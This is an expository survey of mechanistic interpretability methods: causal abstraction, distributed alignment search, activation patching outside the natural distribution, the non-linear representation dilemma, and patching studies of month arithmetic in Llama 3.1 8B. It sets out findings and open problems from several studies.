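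Their explanation is that natural activations usually vary along both connected and disconnected directions, so a learned direction that follows this variation will have a disconnected part even if the network uses it. Makelov and colleagues' test is more informative in GPT-2 than in the toy network, because the MLP layer has hundreds of connected dimensions instead of one. In GPT-2, the test did distinguish the two directions, since the MLP direction lost most of its effect while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect.

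Wu and colleagues also argue that the toy network implements copying in two ways. Along the axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), the contributions to the output are

x − x + x = x

Changing either the first or the last x to 3 gives an output of 3, so both patches support the simple model "copy the input". On this view, causal abstraction allows several correct alignments, and a researcher can distinguish them only by intervening further, for example by changing the middle term.

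Makelov and colleagues had considered the corresponding view of GPT-2, that the MLP layer contains two name-position signals that normally cancel. They thought it unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers. They also pointed to the random weights, which Wu and colleagues do not discuss. The Faithfulness assumption rests on a similar judgement that such coincidences are unlikely.

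Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. Work on causal abstraction usually measures success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and the MLP direction's IIA was only 4 per cent. They consider this a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 solves the task over 90 per cent of the time. They also warn that the logit measure can exaggerate small changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's answer stays the same.

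GPT-2 typically starts with a logit difference of 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of its original answer, so a reduction of 46.7 per cent still leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several heads carry the position signal, and three such components together would change the answer. The edit had a real effect on the logit difference, but the IIA shows that it rarely changed the answer.

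The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only support the hypothesis "return the source's answer", which is true of almost any network that answers the source correctly. The direction may also fail on other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used separate training and test sentences.

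Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and found an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP activations. They also traced where the information appears, and found an IIA of 11 per cent at the input to layer 8, 48 per cent at the output of its attention heads and 69 per cent at the output of the layer. No single head had an IIA above 0, which suggests that the heads represent name position jointly.

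The two groups therefore agree that this MLP layer does not normally carry name position. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a learned direction can change the output as predicted without using the model's normal mechanism. Wu and colleagues show that a disconnected part does not prove a direction unfaithful, and that researchers using DAS and measuring IIA would have rejected this MLP direction anyway.

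### Why one part can have more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It* how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that if an analyst splits an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

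The sum is exact in the toy network because the network is linear. Changing x from 1 to 3 changes the three terms in Wu and colleagues' description by 2, −2 and 2. In the MLP layer of GPT-2, the learned direction contributes 46.7 per cent and the whole layer contributes −8 per cent. By the same additive approximation, the rest of the layer contributes about −55 per cent.

The training objective largely determines how much DAS overstates an effect. Makelov and colleagues trained it to change the logit difference as much as possible, which always rewards a larger effect. In tests on fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input. At the last state before the output, this removed most of the excess effect. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 may overstate the normal effect of name position, since changing it reduced the logit difference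 by 140.7 per cent, while changing the whole residual stream reduced it by only 123.6 per cent.

### Edits outside the natural distribution

Interchange interventions copy natural values but can create unnatural states, so Wu and colleagues are only partly right that these interventions keep to the natural range of activations by construction. In the toy network, every natural hidden state is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so (2, 1, 1) is not natural, and neither is (1, 0, 3), which results from patching the "faithful" unit.

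*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in general. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

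They prove that patching coordinates always gives a natural state only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values is natural. Each value in such a combination occurs in some natural state, so a researcher can start from one natural state and patch in the other values one at a time. If every patch gives a natural state, the final combination is natural too. If the set of natural states has no holes or indentations, it must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the patched axes.

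One response is to choose subspaces that vary almost independently, so that their values combine more freely. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments with this argument. The experiments also take place in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods depart from natural activations:

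- adding the average difference between two conditions, in Llama 3 8B
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, in the same model
- patching with Boundless DAS, a version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

The researchers compared each set of edited activations with the natural ones it should resemble, using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. All three methods produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. The autoencoder did this even though they had not changed any of its features. Steering carries the same risk, especially if the steering vector is large compared with natural changes.

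### Harmless and harmful departures

Leaving the natural distribution does not always matter. Moving along a disconnected direction has no effect on the output. Patching may also create a combination of values that no input produces, but the network can still handle it normally if the next layer responds only to a coarser property, such as whether a coordinate is positive or negative.

Grant and colleagues also construct a network in which an edit gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Four activation values feed three units, each of which outputs zero if its total input is negative. The network assigns the input to class A if the sum of the three outputs is positive. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, the edit adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

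| State | Activation | Outputs of the three units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Natural B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Edited B, first kind | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Edited B, second kind | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

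Both edits change the answer to A, but the first does so through the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who saw only the answers would have no reason to suspect this.

The hidden change can also make an edit that looks successful in one context fail in another, and no researcher can test every context. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that the third unit and a context value both contribute to a new class, C. With a context value of 0.9, all four natural states keep their original class, but the first edited state switches to C.

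Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. Using an unused pathway may be acceptable if a researcher only wants to change the model's answer, but it undermines the edit as evidence of how the model normally reaches that answer.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS. For each patch, they find natural activations that have the combination of concept values the edit should produce, and average them. The penalty, which they call the counterfactual latent loss, increases with the distance between the edited activation and this average. The full objective is

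total loss = ε × penalty + DAS loss

where ε controls the strength of the penalty. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA.

They also tested a version that applies the penalty only along the directions carrying the concept variables. The test used artificial activations with two relevant features and 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the relevant features and an IIA of 0.997. Training with the penalty alone reduced the distance to 0.007 and gave an IIA of 0.999. The penalty also gave better results when they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

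These tasks are simple and artificial. Grant and colleagues also stress that a smaller departure does not guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways, and the penalty applies to harmless and harmful departures alike.

Its target may itself be unnatural. In the four-number network, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero for this average, so the network does not assign it to class A, and an edit that matched the target perfectly would fail.

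### Do natural states give one effect?

Researchers often check whether their edits stay close to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that edited activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Natural activations at the same positions varied in length by about as much. This closeness makes it less likely that general disruption explains the results, but it does not show which pathway an edit used.

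In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can reveal edits that work for the wrong reason. They added hidden pathways to four language models, including GPT-2 Small and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts unless an edit activated them, so the unedited models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see which successful edits depended on them.

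On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful edits that needed a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful edits. A measure based on the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying these edits, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DAS was especially likely to find the pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successful edits on this task got most of their effect from those pathways.

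In a better test, Liu and Chen kept later units within the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same output, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The test identified the visible pathways well, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its usual range and only their combination was unnatural.

Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on later units leaving their normal ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 per cent for one task when they prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the concept. They replaced activations in the residual stream, so the low figures for GPT-2 do not contradict Makelov and colleagues' result for an MLP layer.

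If a researcher could restrict edits to states that ordinary inputs produce, "set x to 3" in the three-unit toy network would mean only (3, 0, 3), and its effect would be determinate. But the researcher could no longer change h3 without changing h1 + h2, and so could not find out which of the two variables the network uses.

In most systems, several natural states share a concept value, so the restriction to natural states only narrows the range of effects. The two natural A states in Grant and colleagues' network both give the answer A, but one gives a sum of 0.25 and the other 0.5. In the invented cholesterol example, both ways of reaching a medium total occur naturally, so the risk is still either 0.1 or 0.8.

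A state can also be natural at one place in the network but not in combination with the rest. Patching GPT-2's whole residual stream at the last word inserts an activation that the model really computed, but the earlier words still have the target's name order. This edit changed the answer in only 54.8 per cent of cases. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) finds that changing one place at a time can make rival hypotheses about interactions hard to tell apart. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference between hypotheses along a predicted interaction was more than ten times as large on joint states as on single-site states.

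## Untrained networks that appear to run an algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for a concept variable by rotating the axes of an activation. Causal abstraction does not require a rotation, and a model might store a concept in a pattern that no rotation can isolate. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the analyst may use any reversible map, then under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be aligned with any algorithm for that task. In experiments, they also found near-perfect alignments in untrained networks with random weights.

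### How an alignment map works

An alignment map φ recodes the activation h, a list of d numbers, as another list of d numbers, φ(h). The recoding must be one-to-one so that the analyst can convert back. The analyst assigns some of the new numbers to each variable of the algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned. To patch a variable, the analyst recodes the activations from a source input and a target input, copies the numbers for that variable from source to target, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. The later layers then compute an output from the patched activation.

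If φ changes nothing, each variable corresponds to a group of the network's own units. In distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues also used reversible neural networks, which can transform the space of activations in complicated, nonlinear ways and still be inverted exactly. They trained these networks in the same way as the rotations.

### The theorem

According to the theorem, if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the same task there is an alignment map that gives an IIA of 100 per cent. The result covers patches that insert values computed on other inputs, which are the patches researchers normally use.

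One of its assumptions is input-injectivity, which means that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have this property with probability one when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

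Output-surjectivity means that for every layer and every possible output, some activation of that layer makes the later layers produce that output. This can fail in a language model whose last layer has too few dimensions for each word to be the most likely one under some activation, although this seems to be rare in practice. The theorem also requires a countable set of inputs, such as all finite texts, and a network large enough to hold the algorithm's variables with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

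The proof builds φ in two stages. The first stage gives every activation that can occur at that layer before a patch a code in which each single number identifies the activation. Any one of these numbers therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. A patch mixes numbers from two codes, and the mixture usually matches no existing code, so φ can be defined to convert it back to any unused activation. The second stage assigns each such mixture an unused activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Output-surjectivity guarantees that a suitable activation exists. Small changes to that activation leave the answer the same, so there are enough suitable activations for every mixture to have its own.

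### A network with four inputs

Suppose a network receives two bits and answers 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. At one layer, its activation has two numbers, h1 and h2. The later layers ignore h2 and answer 1 if h1 is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Activation (h1, h2) | Answer | Code φ(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 01 | (1, 2) | 1 | (2, 2) |
| 10 | (1, 3) | 1 | (3, 3) |
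| 11 | (−1, 4) | 0 | (4, 4) |

By this layer the network has already computed the answer and stored it in h1. An analyst nevertheless claims that the layer stores the first bit, which the network later compares with the second. The analyst takes the first number of the code to represent the first bit, with 1 or 2 meaning 0 and 3 or 4 meaning 1.

To patch the first bit from input 10 into input 00, the analyst copies the 3 from (3, 3) into (1, 1), which gives (3, 1), a code that no input has. The first bit is now supposed to be 1 and the second is still 0, so the algorithm gives the answer 1. The analyst therefore makes (3, 1) convert back to an activation with a positive h1, such as (1, 31).

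The table shows the three patches into input 00 and how a different map would support the rival claim that the layer stores the answer.

| Source | Mixed code | Prediction if the layer stores the first bit | Activation chosen | Prediction if the layer stores the answer | Activation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | (2, 1) | 0 | (−1, 21) | 1 | (1, 21) |
| 10 | (3, 1) | 1 | (1, 31) | 1 | (1, 31) |
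| 11 | (4, 1) | 1 | (1, 41) | 0 | (−1, 41) |

The analyst can fill in all twelve mixed codes in the same way, which gives either claim an IIA of 100 per cent. The network's weights are the same in both cases, and only the conversions the analyst chose differ.

A rotation could not support the claim about the first bit. If that claim were true, patching 11 into 00 and 00 into 11 would both change the answer from 0 to 1, so both would have to raise h1 from −1 to above zero. But with a rotation, the two patches change the activation by equal and opposite amounts, so they can't both raise h1. The claim that the layer stores the answer passes even without a rotation, because patching h1 alone always gives the source's answer.

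### A determinate effect that carries no information

This problem differs from the ambiguity of total cholesterol, where the target value does not determine which component changes. In the four-input network, the map converts each patched code to exactly one activation, so each code gives one answer. The codes (3, 1) and (4, 1) both set the supposed first bit of input 00 to 1, and both give the answer 1, so the effect of setting that bit is determinate.

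If the network met the theorem's assumptions, the analyst would have found the same agreement whatever the layer stored, so an IIA of 100 per cent is no evidence that the layer stores the first bit. Adding a realisation rule doesn't help, because the map already specifies every edit completely. The analyst has to restrict which maps are allowed or test the map further.

### Experiments on random networks

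The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and must output true if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. The researchers trained small three-layer networks to over 99 per cent accuracy, then trained alignment maps on 1.28 million patches and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

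One algorithm for the task computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. Its IIA fell substantially in the third layer when the maps were rotations, which suggests that the network no longer stores the two equalities there in a simple form. But IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, including the third, when the maps were reversible networks. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, on a yes-or-no task where guessing gives about 50 per cent.

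Training did not always find the map that the theorem guarantees. Another algorithm keeps a copy of the first vector and does all the comparisons at the end, and its IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every type of map. A map trained on only 1,000 patches reached over 99 per cent on those patches, but with the full training set IIA never exceeded 55 per cent. The researchers concluded that their reversible networks were probably too small to represent the very complicated map in the proof.

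The researchers then tested whether the middle layer of each Pythia model contains a variable for the order of the names in the indirect object task. Pythia is a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with a reversible network as the map, IIA was 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The researchers could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which could not do the task.

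The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these cases, but its proof suggests how they can arise. Each patch mixes two inputs, and the map can convert the mixture into an activation that leads to the right name, even if the model would not produce that name by itself.

In the largest model, simpler maps became sufficient as training proceeded. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

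| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | High for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear map | Nearly perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

### When the true algorithm is known

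In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a particular algorithm, so they knew the right answer in advance. Let A, B and C each say whether a certain pair of vectors matches. The output can be computed in two equivalent ways:

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

The first formula has the intermediate variables "A and B" and "B and C", while the second has "B" and "A or C". In a network trained to use the first formula, rotations gave an IIA of 100 per cent for that formula in the second layer and about 75 per cent for the other. In a network trained to use the second, the scores were 100 per cent for that formula and about 65 per cent for the first. When the researchers used reversible networks as maps instead of rotations, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks.

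This result is the clearest evidence for restricting the map. A flexible map can find an algorithm in a random network, where there is none, and here it also hid a real difference that a rotation had revealed. But the researchers had trained the network to store the variables in separate groups of units, which suits rotations. In an ordinary network, nobody knows beforehand whether the variables are stored this way.

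### What linearity assumes

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If the analyst allows only linear maps, such as rotations, the test can fail, so a high score can be evidence that the network uses the proposed variable. But the test then relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces. If the hypothesis is false for some concept, the analyst will miss a variable that the network uses. Allowing any map prevents such misses, but the test will then also find variables that the network does not use.

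Evidence is mixed on the hypothesis that networks store variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that researchers have used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, syntax and many other tasks. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. They also cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Several symbols can share one direction, so no linear subspace separates them.

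In some of the Pythia experiments, even linear maps gave an IIA higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may have learned part of the task. Makelov and colleagues' edits through an MLP layer with random weights raise a similar concern, since those edits used only a single direction.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Strictly limiting the maps does not guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its maps assigned each variable to a group of the network's own units and divided the possible activations into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1.

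One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether two bits differ. The researchers tested two algorithms built from simple logic gates and found 159 maps with a perfect IIA and no unnecessary parts, including at least one for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting their units. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

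Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network may contain two copies of a computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which units A and B both copy the input and the output is "A or B". Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so an analyst could report only A or only B, and neither explanation is simpler than the other. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the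 output 1, which the explanation with only B does not predict. The corresponding test on B rules out the explanation with only A.

Further interventions can rule out explanations if the analyst fixes the maps in advance. They help much less if the analyst can adjust the maps after each result, because unrestricted maps can fit all the new results too.

### Can a limit on complexity help?

One reply is to prefer the simplest map that works. The Pythia results give this some support, since only the random model, not the trained one, needed a complex map. An analyst could report how IIA rises with the complexity of the map, instead of a single score.

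It is hard to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a concept by itself instead of finding it in the model. They proposed measuring how easily a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, or how long a description it needs, but did not agree on a standard. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this intuition formally.

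### New inputs

The map in the proof works like a lookup table and doesn't specify what to do with inputs outside the table, so testing on new inputs should reveal such a map. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm, even with a complex map. In the trained model, IIA was still perfect with the complex map and reasonably high with a linear map.

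This is a marked improvement, but testing on new inputs does not detect every empty alignment. In the equality task, maps on random networks scored over 80 per cent on newly generated vectors. A random layer can preserve enough information for the map itself to learn a general method of comparing vectors, which also works on new ones. Likewise, when the researchers knew which formula a network used, the complex maps generalised to new test patches for the wrong formula as well as the right one.

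### Comparison with random networks

Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

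The paper proposes a formal test. The analyst applies the whole method to the real network and to B networks with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the real one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the real network and all 20 random ones have an IIA of 100 per cent, as could happen in the indirect object task, then p = 21/21 = 1, and the perfect score does not distinguish the real network from the random ones.

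The paper applies this test to probes. In BERT, an older language model from Google, probes for the sentiment of film reviews at every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already present in the vectors for individual words, and random layers preserved it.

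Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered at all, whereas keeping the word vectors and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers added anything. Neither test can show which of several rival algorithms a trained network runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that a high IIA for one explanation does not rule out an equally high IIA for an incompatible one.

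### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction by distinguishing whether a system implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm is a good explanation of what the system does. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and accept the theorem's consequence that, if every map is permitted, a suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that implementing a program is trivial if computation is defined loosely enough.

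They still see value in the minimal definition, because an alignment tells the analyst how to control the network. Anyone with the map for the four-input network can make it answer as if it stored the first bit. But that control depends on the conversions the analyst added, so it gives no reason to expect the unedited network to behave like the algorithm in a new situation.

Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should help predict how a system will behave in new cases. They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are both matching or both mismatched. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the same ability should extend to pairs of arrows. If it does not, the proposed algorithm overstated what the child was doing in the original test. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped to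 predict whether language models would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

With this standard, an analyst can test a choice of variable in practice without relying on IIA alone. Adopting it also means accepting the theorem's main point, that an alignment explains little unless the map is restricted. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between tasks and between brains and artificial networks, so an analyst still has to justify the choice of map in each case.

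## Adding months and carrying digits: rival variables for the same behaviour

Even if an analyst allows only linear maps, two different algorithms can fit a network equally well because they give the same answer to every question in a task. For example, one analyst might suppose that the network answers "What month is eight months after October?" by holding a position on a circle of twelve months and moving it forward by eight. Another might suppose that it computes the ordinary sum 10 + 8 = 18 and then converts 18 to June.

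### Two causal models with the same answers

Both models start from the number of the named month, K, and the number of months to add, N. Here K is 10 and N is 8. The models differ in the variable they compute next, where "mod 12" means the remainder after dividing by 12, and a remainder of 0 stands for December:

Circular model: P = (K + N) mod 12, and the answer is month P

Base-ten model: S = K + N, and the answer is month S mod 12

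P is 6 and S is 18, so both models answer June. They agree on every other month question too, and on every edit to K or N. Changing October to March, for example, gives November in both. Patching the intermediate variable from one month question into another doesn't distinguish them either, because both models then give the source question's answer.

The predictions can differ if the analyst patches from a month question into an ordinary sum, such as "3 + 4 =". "Five months after January" and "eight months after October" both have P = 6, but S is 6 for the first and 18 for the second. If the network holds only P, the two patches must have the same effect. If it holds S and uses the same variable for ordinary addition, the first patch should give 6 and the second 18.

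In the base-ten model, S = 6, S = 18 and S = 30 all give P = 6. Setting P to 6 therefore has a well-defined effect on the month but not on the answer to a sum.

### Patching a month question into a sum

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about months, weekdays, 24-hour clock times and sums of two numbers up to 100. For each kind of question, they trained DAS separately to find subspaces for the starting value, the amount to add and the answer.

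The MLP in layer 18 of 32 appears to combine the starting month and the number of months at the end of the prompt. Just before this MLP, patching an eight-dimensional subspace changed the starting month with an IIA of 93.4 per cent, and patching another changed the number of months with an IIA of 97.5 per cent. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and patching the answer gave an IIA of 85.2 per cent.

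They then patched between tasks, using the answer subspaces for both. When they patched from month questions into sums, Llama gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never gave a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, both of which give March, always produced different numbers, which the circular model cannot explain.

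The correct intermediate sum for "twenty months after October", for example, is 30. Across the questions that Llama had answered wrongly, 63 per cent of patches still recovered the correct sum, so Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

Patching in the opposite direction also worked. The activation from "6 + 8 =" should turn the answer to any month question into February, and such patches succeeded about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without an edit. DAS had not trained on patches between tasks, so it could not have fitted its subspaces to these results.

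Llama's errors also support the base-ten model. It answered every month question correctly for sums up to 12, but only 68 per cent for sums from 13 to 24 and 31 per cent for higher sums. If Llama were moving round a circle, going past December should not make the question harder. Patches from ordinary sums became less reliable in much the same way, so the effect of P = 6 on the month is not quite determinate in practice, because a sum of 6 produces June more reliably than a sum of 18.

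### A sum stored on several circles

"Base-ten" does not mean that Llama adds column by column, as people do on paper. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict

sin(2πS/T) and cos(2πS/T)

for every period T up to 150. Together, these two numbers give the position of S on a circle with T places. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the same probes revealed circles in the month, weekday and clock questions.

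The sums 6 and 18 have the same position on a circle of 2, but different positions on a circle of 5 (1 and 3) and a circle of 10 (6 and 8). On a circle of 12, they would have the same position. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which may also explain why Llama sometimes gave 114 instead of 14.

The researchers found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer 18 MLP, that write strongly to the answer subspace for addition. The neurons fall into groups, each of which handles one period. The table shows Llama's accuracy with either these 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP set to zero. For months, weekdays and hours, the amount to add was at most one full cycle.

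| Questions | No edit | Other neurons set to zero | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Steering gave weaker evidence. When the researchers moved the activation to the positions on these circles that correspond to a different sum, the answers changed as expected on average. But they had to make the circular components ten times their natural size, and the edit largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January".

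The evidence is also less clear for weekdays. When the researchers counted Monday as 1, patches from weekday questions into sums gave numbers four higher than they expected. They therefore counted Monday as 5 when patching from sums into weekday questions, but steering gave the most consistent results with Saturday as 0 and Monday as 2. They acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. Because they chose the numbering after seeing the results, the weekday patches are a weaker test than the month patches, where January was 1 throughout.

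The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It also does not explain how later layers convert the sum to a month.

### Where the months do form a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the earlier case for circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, a study of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At the word naming the month, the activations for the twelve months lie in order around a circle. The researchers moved an activation to another month's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the month to the end of the prompt.

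Engels and colleagues described these circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in such tasks. But their edit changes K, the starting month, which is a variable in both causal models. The edit shows that later layers use the circle to identify the month, but not that they add by moving around it. GPT-2 has similar circles, yet it answered only 10 of the 144 month questions correctly.

Another circle appears after the addition. At the end of the prompt, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer could already be patched after layer 18. At layer 28 of the same model, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the answers. Steering along the curve from one day to another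 moved the output through the days between them in order, whereas steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours.

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found a similar division in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Edits to the month in the question were most effective in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and edits to the predicted month in the last third.

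Most of these findings describe different stages of the computation. Llama 3.1 represents the named month on one circle, computes a sum using base-ten periods, and later represents the answer on another circle. The accounts conflict only if someone claims the addition itself is a rotation around the circle of months. The results of patching into ordinary sums are strong evidence against that claim for Llama 3.1, but nobody ran those patches on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B.

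Positions between two named points on a circle may have no meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered weekday activations around their circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the circle held seven separate states. A point between Monday and Tuesday does not seem to mean late on Monday, because clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much as clock times did. Setting the day to halfway between Monday and Tuesday is therefore an exact edit, but it does not specify a value of any concept the model is known to use.

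### Is there a carry?

Addition on paper uses another intermediate variable, the carry. In 47 + 28, the units add up to 15, so a person writes 5 and carries 1 to the tens, which gives 75. Without the carry, the answer would be 65.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes this carry among the variables a method should locate. Its test pairs are designed so that patching always adds or removes a carry, which also changes the tens digit of the answer. *MIB* warns that a subspace that seems to hold the carry probably holds that digit.

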